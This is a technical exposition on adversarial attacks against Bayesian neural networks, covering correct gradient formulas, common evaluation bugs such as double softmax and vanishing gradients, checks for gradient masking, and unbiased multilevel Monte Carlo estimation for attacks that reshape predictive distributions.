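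| Input change | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Averaged probability | Loss of the averaged prediction | Average of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| none | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| $+1$ | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 |

Raising the input improves the model's averaged prediction. It increases the average loss only because the second draw, which was already wrong, becomes more wrong.

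The gap between the two gradients is a covariance across draws:

$$\nabla \log \bar p - \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \nabla \log p_s = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p_s, \nabla \log p_s)}{\bar p} .$$

In the example, the gap is $0.1125/0.5 = 0.225$. The gap is zero when all draws give the true class the same probability at $x$, even if their slopes differ, or when the loss is linear in the prediction, as when the attacker lowers $\bar p$ itself. Otherwise, the two gradients generally differ, and their gap approaches a fixed nonzero value as the number of draws $N$ grows, whereas the bias from sharing draws in a point attack shrinks as $1/N$.

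*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) derives the weighted gradient for BNNs and uses it in FGSM attacks on MNIST. It mentions the unweighted gradient as an alternative and reports that the models' uncertainty behaved similarly under it. So the choice of gradient does not always change the result, although the comparison covered uncertainty, not the attacks' success rates.

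### Why the attacker's goal matters

Minus the logarithm is convex, so the average loss is never smaller than the loss of the averaged prediction. An attacker who raises the average loss raises an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction, but that loss can still fall, as it does in the table. For this reason, Feng and colleagues call the unweighted gradient a weaker attack when the loss is convex.

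The same inequality can help an attacker who wants the model to predict a particular wrong class. This attacker tries to lower the log loss for that class. The average loss is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction, so lowering the average far enough lowers both. In the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), entrants attacked image classifiers that they could not inspect. The team that came third in the targeted-attack track compared both objectives on a group of networks and found that minimising the average loss worked better for a given number of steps. The team thought this was because a logarithm outside the average couples the networks and makes the loss hard to optimise.

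### Expectation over transformation

The standard method of attacking an averaged prediction comes from work on randomised defences. Such a defence might resize each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient from one random version is a poor guide to the next. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked these defences with *expectation over transformation* (EOT). If $t$ is a random transformation and $f$ gives the class probabilities, the attacker targets the average of $f(t(x))$ and uses

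$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla f(t(x))] .$$

The attacker samples transformations at every step and averages the gradients of the *probabilities*. In a Bayesian model, a random posterior draw replaces the random transformation. The result is the weighted gradient without the division by $\bar p$. Omitting this division changes the gradient's length but not its direction. FGSM and sign-based PGD use only the sign of each coordinate, so their steps stay the same.

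A paper that says it uses EOT may use either formula. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and maximised the average *log*-probability of a chosen wrong class, which leads to the unweighted gradient. That suited the goal of making objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints, because the classifier judged each photograph separately and there was no averaged prediction to attack. It classified the paper's 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

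In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) faced the same choice with classifiers that average their predictions over noisy copies of the input. They put the logarithm outside the average and call the solution of the other version "wrong". With the logarithm inside, the attacker looks for an input that fools the underlying network despite the noise, rather than one that fools the averaged classifier. They call the distinction crucial in practice because earlier researchers had found attacks with the logarithm inside ineffective.

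### Experiments that used the unweighted gradient

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, define a BNN's prediction as an average over posterior draws. Their FGSM attack (their equation 2) follows the unweighted average of the draws' loss gradients. This fits their definition of the worst perturbation as the one that maximises the average loss, but the average loss is not the loss of the averaged prediction, which is what the attack is tested against. The follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), keeps the same expected gradient.

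Carbone and colleagues' main theorem is that the unweighted gradient vanishes for very large networks with unlimited data. In that limit, all the sampled networks make the same predictions on inputs that resemble the data, so the weighted gradient vanishes there too. The distinction between the two gradients matters for the finite networks in the paper's experiments, where sampled networks can make different predictions. It also matters once an attack has moved the input away from the data, where the networks can differ even in the limit.

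Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, attacked networks sampled with SGLD. Their equation 7 sets the gradient of the ensemble's loss equal to the average of the individual networks' gradients, which they say "follows directly" from equation 3. But equation 3 averages probabilities, and their loss is the cross-entropy. Differentiating the logarithm of that average gives the weighted gradient, so equation 7 does not follow. It would hold if the loss were linear in the probabilities.

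They wanted to attack large ensembles while loading one network at a time. The weighted gradient also allows this, because the attacker only needs to keep running totals of $p_s$ and $\nabla p_s$.

The error also makes their main comparison unfair. They report that the SGLD ensembles resist attack much better than an ordinary network, and that resistance grows with the number of draws. The two gradients are identical for a single network, so they attacked the ordinary network correctly, but they used the wrong gradient on the ensembles, which may have weakened the attack. Their results therefore do not separate the benefit of Bayesian averaging from the effect of the faulty gradient.

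Feng and colleagues found a related fault in the code for Zhang and colleagues' 2021 defence. The attack took its gradient from one randomly chosen draw, which gives the unweighted gradient on average, but with added noise. The PGD step size was also at least 10,000, far larger than the budget. At that size, every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves to the edge of its allowed range, and the attack cannot make fine adjustments. Feng and colleagues reduced the step size to a tenth of the budget.

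### Applying softmax twice

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or *logit*, $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Standard attack software takes logits and applies softmax inside its loss function. A BNN has to apply softmax to each draw's logits before averaging, so its output is already probabilities. If the attacker passes these to the standard loss, the software treats them as logits and applies softmax again. Feng and colleagues found this mistake in the code for all four papers they re-examined.

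The second softmax flattens the probabilities. Suppose there are ten classes and the averaged prediction gives the true class a probability of 1 and the rest 0. The second softmax turns the 1 into $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$. If the averaged prediction instead gives a wrong class a probability of 1, the true class gets about 0.085 after the second softmax. The loss therefore stays between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the correct loss starts at zero and has no upper limit.

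The mistake can also change the attack's direction. Writing $q_k$ for the output of the second softmax, the gradient of the faulty loss is

$$-\nabla \bar p_y + \sum_k q_k \nabla \bar p_k ,$$

where $y$ is the true class. The correct gradient points along $-\nabla \bar p_y$ alone. With two classes, the extra sum is only a multiple of $\nabla \bar p_y$, so a sign-based attack would take the same steps apart from rounding errors. With more classes, the sum can pull the attack in other directions.

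The remedy is to remove softmax from the loss and take the logarithm of the averaged probability. Feng and colleagues add a tiny constant to this probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

### Gradients that round to zero

Even with the right formula, a very confident network can leave the attacker without a usable gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the log loss for one network as

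$$(p_y - 1)\nabla z_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \nabla z_k .$$

If the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by 200, each of the other classes has a probability of about $e^{-200} \approx 10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores these probabilities as 0 and $p_y$ as exactly 1, which makes every term in the gradient zero. The attack never leaves its starting point, and the evaluation counts the input as robust. Feng and colleagues describe this as numerical overflow caused by large logits, although strictly the probabilities underflow to zero.

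Dividing the logits by a constant restores the gradient. In a two-class problem, dividing by 100 reduces a logit gap of 200 to 2, which gives the less likely class a probability of 0.12. When Croce and Hein tested a published image classifier with its original logits, almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits was enough to make the robustness test much more accurate. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) replaces the fixed constant with a scaling factor derived to minimise the rounding error.

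Rescaling all the logits leaves a single network's predicted class unchanged, but it may change the class predicted by an average of several networks, because a very confident draw loses some influence on the average. Feng and colleagues therefore computed their attacks on rescaled networks but measured success on the original ones.

They re-examined the experiments by Carbone and colleagues and found the unweighted gradient, the double softmax and the vanishing gradients. With all three corrected, 40-step PGD defeated the models almost completely. The published comparison corrects all three at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

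### Checks for a faulty attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term *obfuscated gradients* for defences whose design deprives the attacker of useful gradients while the model remains vulnerable. The broader term, *gradient masking*, also covers accidental cases. Feng and colleagues recommend seven checks for anyone testing a BNN:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, at least when the loss is convex.
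2. Make sure that the code applies softmax only once.
3. Freeze the normalisation layers but keep random components such as dropout switched on. Normalisation layers left in training mode rescale each input using the rest of its batch, so a batch made up entirely of attacked images can give itself away.
4. Monitor the gradients throughout the attack. They should never vanish to zero.
5. Increase the budget to see whether the model breaks, and look for obfuscated gradients. If the model still holds, attack one fixed draw, or several.
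6. If PGD fails, try a stronger set of attacks such as AutoAttack.
7. Design the attack for the whole prediction system. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, the attack should target the uncertainty as well as the predicted class.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. In their tests on more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of 13 by over 10%.

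*Strength in Numbers* (2018) describes another way to check for masking in an ensemble that averages probabilities. The attacker bypasses softmax and lowers the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, then keeps doubling the number of PGD steps until accuracy stops falling.

None of these checks replaces measuring $\bar p$ itself before and after an attack. In the two-draw example, the averaged probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55, which immediately exposes the wrong direction. An attack that merely stalls is harder to recognise. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five warning signs:

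- One-step attacks beat many-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the model beat attacks with full access.
- Unlimited budgets fail to break the model completely.
- Random search succeeds where gradients fail.
- Larger budgets bring no more success.

Other researchers later treated the absence of these signs as proof that gradients were sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five signs do not cover every case, so a model can pass the test even when its apparent robustness comes from masked gradients.

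## Attacks that reshape the whole predictive distribution

A point attack changes one number computed from the PPD without controlling the rest of the distribution. An attacker who wants to raise a wine's predicted quality and also make the prediction less certain has to control the mean and the spread together. In a distribution attack, the attacker chooses a complete target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and looks for the allowed input whose PPD is closest to it.

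Arce and colleagues measure closeness by the KL divergence from the target to the PPD:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_A \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x', \mathcal{D})\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}[\log \pi_A(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}[\log p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})] .$$

The first term does not depend on the input, so the attacker only has to minimise the second, which is the PPD's average log loss on outcomes drawn from the target. If the target puts all its probability on one class, this is the ordinary log loss for that class, and the attack becomes a targeted attack on the averaged prediction.

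KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order chosen here has consequences. When the target is normal with mean $\mu_A$ and variance $\sigma_A^2$, and the PPD is normal with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the divergence is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{v}{\sigma_A^2} + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + (\mu_A - m)^2}{2v} - \frac{1}{2} .$$

When the PPD and the target have the same mean, a PPD with a quarter of the target's variance has a divergence of 0.81, while one with four times the target's variance has a divergence of 0.32. Widening a PPD that is too narrow can therefore reduce the divergence more than narrowing one that is too wide. The order of the divergence's arguments also simplifies sampling, because the attacker draws outcomes from $\pi_A$, which stays fixed during the attack while the PPD changes.

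### The gradient

Differentiating the logarithm puts the PPD in a denominator. Both the PPD and its gradient are averages over the posterior, so the gradient of the objective is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}[h(y)], \qquad h(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}[\nabla p(y \mid x', \theta)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}[p(y \mid x', \theta)]} .$$

This is Proposition 2 of Arce and colleagues. The ratio $h(y)$ is the weighted gradient from the previous section, with the true class replaced by an outcome from the target.

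Its four conditions are similar to those for a point attack. The log of the PPD must be integrable under the target and differentiable in $x'$, and the gradients of the PPD's log and of the likelihood must each be bounded by a fixed integrable function. These conditions do not cover how well an attacker can estimate the result from samples, which is the harder problem here.

### Why sample averages give a biased ratio

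The obvious estimate draws $M$ parameter settings from the posterior and replaces both averages with sample means:

$$h_M(y) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{M} \nabla p(y \mid x', \theta^{(s)})}{\sum_{s=1}^{M} p(y \mid x', \theta^{(s)})} .$$

The ratio of the two sample means is biased, even though each mean is correct on average. The two-draw example, where the weighted gradient was 0.1, shows the size of the error. Suppose its two parameter settings now make up the entire posterior, each with probability one half, and the attacker samples from it.

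With one draw, the estimate is either 0.25 or $-0.5$. The average, $-0.125$, is the unweighted gradient and has the wrong sign. With two draws, the attacker gets one of each setting half the time, and the estimate is the correct 0.1. Otherwise both draws are the same, and the estimate is again 0.25 or $-0.5$. The average over all cases is $-0.0125$, still with the wrong sign. The average rises to 0.052 with four draws, 0.079 with eight and about 0.099 with a hundred.

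The estimates are too low because a sample with too many copies of the second setting has a small denominator. The slope is negative in that setting, so the small denominator magnifies a negative numerator.

The same ratio appears in the design of experiments, where a researcher adjusts an experiment to make its expected result as informative as possible. *Unbiased MLMC Stochastic Gradient-Based Optimization of Bayesian Experimental Designs* (Goda, Hironaka and colleagues, 2020) shows that the ratio's bias shrinks in proportion to $1/M$ under conditions discussed below. The paper's simplest test has one design parameter with a known best value. With $M = 1$, the search moved away from that value, and with $M = 2$ it hardly moved. With larger samples of up to 64 draws, it moved closer at first but then settled on the wrong value.

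More steps cannot fix this, because a search that always uses $M$ draws follows the correct gradient of a different objective, the expected log loss of an average over $M$ random draws. This expected loss is never smaller than the loss of the full average, and its minimum can be at a different point.

Separate batches for the two factors removed the bias in a point attack, but they do not remove it from a ratio, because the average of $1/D$ is larger than one over the average of $D$. With one draw for the numerator and another for the denominator, the expected estimate in the example is $0.05 \times 3.125 \approx 0.156$, which is too high. Separate batches can also make the estimate arbitrarily large when the denominator is unusually small. Using the same draws for both sums prevents this, because $h_M$ is then a weighted average of the draws' scores, $\nabla \log p$, and can never exceed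 the largest of them.

The bias is worst when the target lies far from the current prediction, because a few draws can then dominate a large sample. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.75 and two draws predict wine scores of 6.0 and 6.2. A target outcome of 12 is about eight times as likely under the second draw as under the first, so the second draw gets about eight times the weight.

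The ratio is exact if the model's owner predicts with a fixed, stored set of posterior draws and the attacker computes the ratio from all of the same draws, because the average over that set is the model's actual prediction. The bias arises when the attacker draws new samples from the posterior or uses only some of the stored draws at each step.

### Removing the bias with a random level

An attacker can make the bias small by using many draws at every step. Multilevel Monte Carlo (MLMC) removes it altogether while using only a few draws at most steps. Let level $\ell$ use $M_\ell = M_0 2^\ell$ draws, so that each level doubles the sample. Since $h_{M_\ell}$ approaches $h$ as the sample grows, the true value equals the first estimate plus all later corrections:

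$$h = \mathbb{E}[h_{M_0}] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[h_{M_\ell} - h_{M_{\ell-1}}\right] .$$

This is a *telescoping sum*, in which each term cancels part of the one before it, leaving only the limit. In the example with $M_0 = 1$, the sum begins $-0.125 + 0.1125 + 0.065 + 0.027$, and the remaining terms add 0.021 to reach 0.1.

Nobody can compute infinitely many corrections, so the attacker picks one level at random. If level $\ell$ has probability $w_\ell$ and $\Delta_\ell$ is a random quantity whose mean is the correction at that level (with $\Delta_0 = h_{M_0}$), the estimate is $\Delta_\ell / w_\ell$. Its expectation is

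$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty} w_\ell \, \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_\ell]}{w_\ell} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[\Delta_\ell] = h .$$

The division compensates for the rarity of the higher levels. The table shows this for the example, with each level $2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$ times less likely than the one below it.

| Level | Draws | Expected plug-in estimate | Expected correction | Probability of the level | Correction divided by probability |
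|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $-0.125$ | $-0.125$ | 0.646 | $-0.19$ |
| 1 | 2 | $-0.0125$ | 0.1125 | 0.229 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.065 | 0.081 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.079 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.95 |

Almost two thirds of the estimates come from level 0 and point the wrong way on average. The rest are larger and bring the overall mean to exactly 0.1, the true gradient. A single estimate is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, eight times the gradient. Decreasing step sizes average this noise out, as in a point attack.

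### Antithetic coupling

The noise depends on how the attacker computes each correction. The plain method draws $M_\ell$ settings, computes $h_{M_\ell}$ from all of them, and subtracts the estimate from the first half. Goda and colleagues instead split the sample into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and subtract the average of the two half-sample estimates:

$$\Delta_\ell = h_{M_\ell} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h^{(a)} + h^{(b)}\right) .$$

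Each half-sample estimate has the same expectation as $h_{M_{\ell-1}}$, so the mean correction is unchanged. This is called *antithetic coupling* because the errors in the two halves tend to offset each other.

To see why it helps, write the estimate as a smooth function $\varphi$ of the sampled numerator and denominator. Let $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ be the errors in these two averages for each half. The error for the full sample is exactly $(\delta_a + \delta_b)/2$. Expanding $\varphi$ around the true averages, the constant terms cancel, and so do the first-order terms, since the full sample's error is the mean of the other two. To second order, this leaves

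$$\Delta_\ell \approx -\tfrac{1}{8}\,(\delta_a - \delta_b)^\top H\, (\delta_a - \delta_b),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\varphi$ (one such matrix for each coordinate of the gradient). Sampling errors shrink as $1/\sqrt{M_\ell}$, so the correction shrinks as $1/M_\ell$ and its square as $1/M_\ell^2$. Doubling the sample cuts the squared correction fourfold.

The plain correction cancels only the constant term, as Wang and Wang (2022), in *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo methods for intractable distributions*, point out. It equals the antithetic correction plus $\tfrac{1}{2}(h^{(b)} - h^{(a)})$. Swapping the two halves leaves the first part alone and reverses the sign of the second, so their product averages to zero. For one coordinate of the gradient, the mean squares therefore add:

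$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_{\text{plain}}^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_{\text{antithetic}}^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}\left(h_{M_{\ell-1}}\right) .$$

The variance of an estimate from $M$ draws normally falls as $1/M$, so the mean square of the plain correction at best halves at each level. Goda and colleagues conjectured this limit, and the identity supports it.

In the two-draw example, the antithetic correction at level 1 is exactly zero when the two draws are the same setting and 0.225 when they differ. Its mean square is 0.025, compared with 0.096 for the plain version. By level 4 the mean squares are 0.00047 and 0.0058, so the advantage has grown from about fourfold to twelvefold, and it doubles with every further level.

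### Choosing the level weights

Let the level probabilities be proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$, and let the mean squared correction fall as $2^{-\beta\ell}$. A large $\tau$ makes high levels rare, which saves draws, but the attacker then has to divide by a smaller probability when one comes up. Two sums determine which values of $\tau$ are usable:

$$\text{expected cost} \propto \sum_\ell 2^{-\tau\ell}\, 2^{\ell} = \sum_\ell 2^{(1-\tau)\ell}, \qquad \text{mean square} \propto \sum_\ell \frac{2^{-\beta\ell}}{2^{-\tau\ell}} = \sum_\ell 2^{(\tau-\beta)\ell} .$$

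The first is finite only if $\tau > 1$ and the second only if $\tau < \beta$. The plain correction has $\beta = 1$ at best, so no $\tau$ meets both conditions. The antithetic correction has $\beta = 2$ when its square falls fourfold per level, so any $\tau$ between 1 and 2 works. Goda and colleagues use $\tau = 1.5$, which requires about 2.2 draws per estimate on average when $M_0 = 1$.

Their measurements show that $\beta = 2$ is optimistic. In the one-parameter test, $\beta$ was about 1.64, which means a threefold drop per level. In their more realistic problem, choosing 15 times to take blood samples after a drug dose, $\beta$ was 0.80 at the start of the search, 1.36 halfway through and 1.47 at the end. At the start, no value of $\tau$ keeps both the computation and the variance finite. Even at the end, $\tau = 1.5$ was slightly too high. Goda and colleagues acknowledge this but saw no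 sign of trouble in the runs.

An attack also moves the input, so $\beta$ can change as the attack proceeds. Arce and colleagues set $\tau$ heuristically. A safer approach would be to measure the mean squared correction at the first several levels, both at the original input and near the end of the attack, and choose $\tau$ below the slower of the two decay rates.

In the blood-sampling problem, removing the bias made little difference to the expected information gain. The unbiased search reached 4.544, and the biased search reached 4.535 with a single draw per estimate, though the two chose different sampling times. Both used *importance sampling*, which reduces the bias by drawing parameter settings mostly from the region that matters for the outcome in question. The biased search may be enough for an attacker who only wants to do damage, but someone measuring the worst case would need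 to know how far it falls short.

Even when $\tau$ is well chosen, the number of draws per step has infinite variance. The variance is finite only if $\sum_\ell 2^{(2-\tau)\ell}$ is finite, which requires $\tau > 2$, but $\tau$ must stay below $\beta$, which is at most 2. A rare step can therefore need an enormous number of draws, even though the average is small.

Chopin, Crucinio and Singh (2024), in *Towards a turnkey approach to unbiased Monte Carlo estimation of smooth functions*, prove that the amount of computation has infinite variance for a closely related estimator of a log-likelihood. They also used MLMC gradients to recover two images from noisy mixtures of them. The number of samples per gradient had a mean of 12 and a variance of 22,400, compared with a mean of 10 and a variance of 90 for their own method, which cuts off a Taylor series at a random point. The final errors were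 similar, and the MLMC version was the fastest overall, taking 9 seconds compared with 15 and 19 for two versions of the Taylor method.

The Taylor method also estimates the gradient of the logarithm of an average, so an attacker could use it in place of MLMC. But when the individual likelihoods vary too much, as in a 20-dimensional test by Chopin and colleagues, it would need far more than $10^8$ draws per estimate for its variance to be finite.

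A simpler remedy for the erratic compute is to cap the level. If the highest level is $L$, the telescoping sum stops at $\mathbb{E}[h_{M_L}]$, so the remaining bias is that of a plug-in estimate with $M_L$ draws. With $M_0 = 1$ and a cap of 10, the estimator has the same bias as a plug-in estimate with 1,024 draws but uses a small fraction of the compute on average.

### When the theory applies

Goda and colleagues prove the fast decay under two conditions, given here for the attack. The score $\nabla \log p(y \mid x', \theta)$ must be bounded over all outcomes and parameter settings. And for some $u > 2$, the ratio

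$$\frac{p(y \mid x', \theta)}{p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})}$$

must have a finite $u$-th moment when $y$ comes from the target and $\theta$ from the posterior. The decay rate is then $\beta = \min(u, 4)/2$. The fourfold drop therefore requires four finite moments, and with barely more than two moments $\beta$ is barely above 1.

The regression models that Arce and colleagues attack do not meet the first condition, because the score of a normal likelihood grows without limit as the outcome moves away from the prediction.

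The second condition depends on the target. Take a linear model with known noise variance $\sigma^2$ and epistemic variance $s^2$ at the current input, and a normal target with four times the PPD's variance. Working out the integral shows that the $u$-th moment is finite only if

$$\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} < \frac{1}{4u^2 - 5u} .$$

The ratio of epistemic variance to noise variance, $s^2/\sigma^2$, must be less than 1/6 for $u$ just above 2 and less than 1/44 for $u = 4$. For a linear model, this ratio is typically about the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations. It is roughly 0.002 for the wine data, well within both limits, but about 0.2 for a model with two coefficients and ten observations, which exceeds both.

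These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an attack may work without them. In the linear model with simulated data, Arce and colleagues found that histograms of the estimated gradients centred on the exact values. This is good evidence that the estimates are unbiased, but weaker evidence that their variance is finite, since the values that would make it infinite are too rare to show up in a histogram.

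Wang and Wang prove a more general result that does not need a bounded score. They require the function of the averages to be smooth near the true values, the sampled quantities to have more than two finite moments, and the higher moments of the corrections to satisfy a separate bound. The less smooth the function is, the more moments the result requires. Haji-Ali and Spence (2023), in *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Biased and Antithetic Sampling*, study the larger of two values, a function with a kink where the expansion above fails. They also need more than two moments, and their bound on the squared correction falls by a factor of less than $2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$ per level, however many moments exist. A ratio has no kink as long as its denominator stays away from zero.

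All of these results assume independent draws, which an MCMC chain does not provide. Wang and Wang show how to replace each draw with an unbiased estimate from a pair of coupled chains. These estimates can be zero or negative, which can cause problems in a denominator. They therefore add a random shift to any value too close to zero.

### Algorithm 2

Arce and colleagues combine these pieces in their Algorithm 2:

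1. Start at the original input, $x' = x$.
2. Draw one outcome $y$ from the target distribution.
3. Draw $R$ levels independently, with probabilities proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$.
4. For each level, draw $M_\ell = M_0 2^\ell$ parameter settings from the posterior. At level 0, compute the plug-in ratio. At higher levels, compute the ratio from the full sample and subtract the average of the ratios from its two halves.
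5. Divide each result by the probability of its level, average over the $R$ levels, and reverse the sign. This is the gradient estimate.
6. Take a small step in the opposite direction, project $x'$ back onto the $\epsilon$-ball if it has left it, and return to step 2.

Step 4 takes little extra computation. The attacker evaluates the likelihood and its gradient once per parameter setting and adds up the results separately for each half. Adding the two totals gives the total for the full sample.

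Likelihoods of distant outcomes can be small enough to round to zero, which would make the ratio zero divided by zero. An attacker can avoid this by subtracting the largest log-likelihood from all the log-likelihoods before exponentiating. This multiplies every likelihood by the same constant, so the ratio does not change.

All $R$ levels in a step share one outcome drawn from the target, so increasing $R$ does not reduce the noise from that draw. Goda and colleagues pair each random level with its own outer sample and average 2,000 of them at every step. Drawing a separate outcome for each level here would add almost no computation, because sampling from the target is fast and most of the computation goes into the posterior draws. In a classifier, the attacker can remove this noise by summing over the classes, weighted by their target probabilities.

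### Results on three regression datasets

Arce and colleagues test the distribution attack on the same wine, energy and housing data as the point attack. The target for each test input is a normal distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original PPD. The table gives the average KL divergence between the target and the attacked PPD, and shows how far the attacked PPD has moved from the original.

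| Dataset | Divergence measured against | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.2$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | attacker's target | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Wine | original PPD | 0 | 1.30 | 7.55 |
| Energy | attacker's target | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
| Energy | original PPD | 0 | 0.47 | 2.98 |
| Housing | attacker's target | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Housing | original PPD | 0 | 2.85 | 11.35 |

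Arce and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks bring the PPD closer to the target. This is true for the wine and energy data, but the housing result gets slightly worse when the budget rises from 0.2 to 0.5. That difference is well within the reported uncertainty of about 0.25.

The formula for the divergence between two normal distributions suggests a reason. If the attack moves the mean to the target but leaves the variance unchanged, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{4} + 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.81$, which almost matches the reported 0.82. In these linear models, the attacker can change only the epistemic part of the variance, which is very small in a model fitted to thousands of districts. So the housing attack seems to have reached the target mean at $\epsilon = 0.2$, after which it could barely reduce the divergence further.

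At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the divergence from the original PPD is 2.85, which fits this explanation, since moving only the mean would give $4.00 - 0.81 = 3.19$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the divergence rises to 11.35, which does not fit, because a PPD at the target mean with its original variance would still give 3.19. The larger budget evidently moved the predictions for some inputs much further from the originals without bringing them closer to the target, and the paper does not explain why.

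The divergences in the table mostly reflect the position of the mean. Without an attack, the variance contributes only 0.81 to the divergence in each dataset, which is 4% of the total for wine. The falling divergences therefore show that the attack moves predictions towards the target, but they are poor evidence that it manipulates uncertainty, as Arce and colleagues interpret them to show.

On the wine data, the attack also appears to achieve less than the budget allows. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the point attack left the mean prediction 1.39 from a very similar target. With the variance unchanged, that distance would give a divergence of roughly 1.9, but the distribution attack lowered the divergence only to 8.41. Algorithm 2 probably stopped before finding the best change for many of the wines, and its noisier gradients may be the reason.

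Experiments on simulated data confirm that the variance is harder to change than the mean. The target distribution had the original mean but four times the variance, so shifting the mean could not help. With 1,000 observations, almost all the variance is noise that the input cannot affect, so Arce and colleagues considered the attack unlikely to work and reduced the dataset to ten observations. Most of the attacked inputs then moved away from the training data, towards regions where the model is less certain. For one input close to the data, a budget of 1 was still not enough to match the target, even though the two input variables had a standard deviation of only 1.

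### The winery again

The last regression experiment reuses the winery example, in which a three-neuron BNN predicts the wine's quality. This time, the winery wants the rating agency to overestimate the wine's quality and be less sure of it. The target is again a normal distribution, with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original PPD.

With an $L_2$ budget of 0.7, the attack raises the mean considerably and visibly widens the PPD. The probability that the wine scores above 7.5 rises from almost zero to more than 0.9. The variance is easier to change here than in the linear models, probably because the sampled networks fit the same data in different ways and their predictions differ more as the input moves away from that data.

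The large jump in probability mostly reflects the shift in the mean. If the PPD has a standard deviation of 0.75, moving its mean to about 8.5 is enough to put 90% of the probability above 7.5. A wider PPD with the same mean would put less there. As in the point attack, the target lies beyond the top of the quality scale.

A normal target has only two parameters, so the winery could have avoided the ratio by using a point attack with $g(y) = (y, y^2)$. This attack moves the mean and the mean square together, and those two values determine the variance. Its gradient contains only products of averages, so using a separate batch for each average gives an unbiased estimate. The attacker would have to choose how to weight errors in the two components, since $y^2$ varies over a much larger range than $y$. The KL attack sets this weighting automatically, and it can also target shapes that a mean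 and a variance cannot describe, such as a PPD with two peaks.

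## What changes between MCMC samples and variational samples

Algorithms 1 and 2 assume that the attacker can draw independent parameter settings from the posterior. This is easy for a conjugate linear model but rarely possible for other models. MCMC draws depend on one another and on the chain's starting point, while variational draws are independent but come from an approximation to the posterior.

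MCMC draws are correlated, which makes the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate, but running the chain for longer reduces this error. Variational draws come from an approximation to the posterior, so they estimate the gradient of an approximate predictive distribution. If the attacker is targeting the exact posterior predictive distribution (PPD), more variational draws make the estimate more precise but don't remove the error from the approximation.

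### Burn-in and effective sample size

The first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), is a simple stand-in for an MCMC chain. Take a single parameter whose posterior is standard normal, and let

$$\theta_{t+1} = \rho\,\theta_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

with $\rho = 0.9$. Neighbouring draws then have a correlation of 0.9, and draws $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $0.9^k$.

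*Burn-in bias* comes from the chain's starting point. If the chain starts 10 posterior standard deviations from the mean, its expected distance is 3.5 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. An average over the first 1,000 draws is off by 0.1 standard deviations in expectation. Discarding the first 50 draws reduces this error to less than 0.001.

Correlation between draws remains after the burn-in. For a long chain, the variance of an average over $N$ draws is

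$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \rho^k\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

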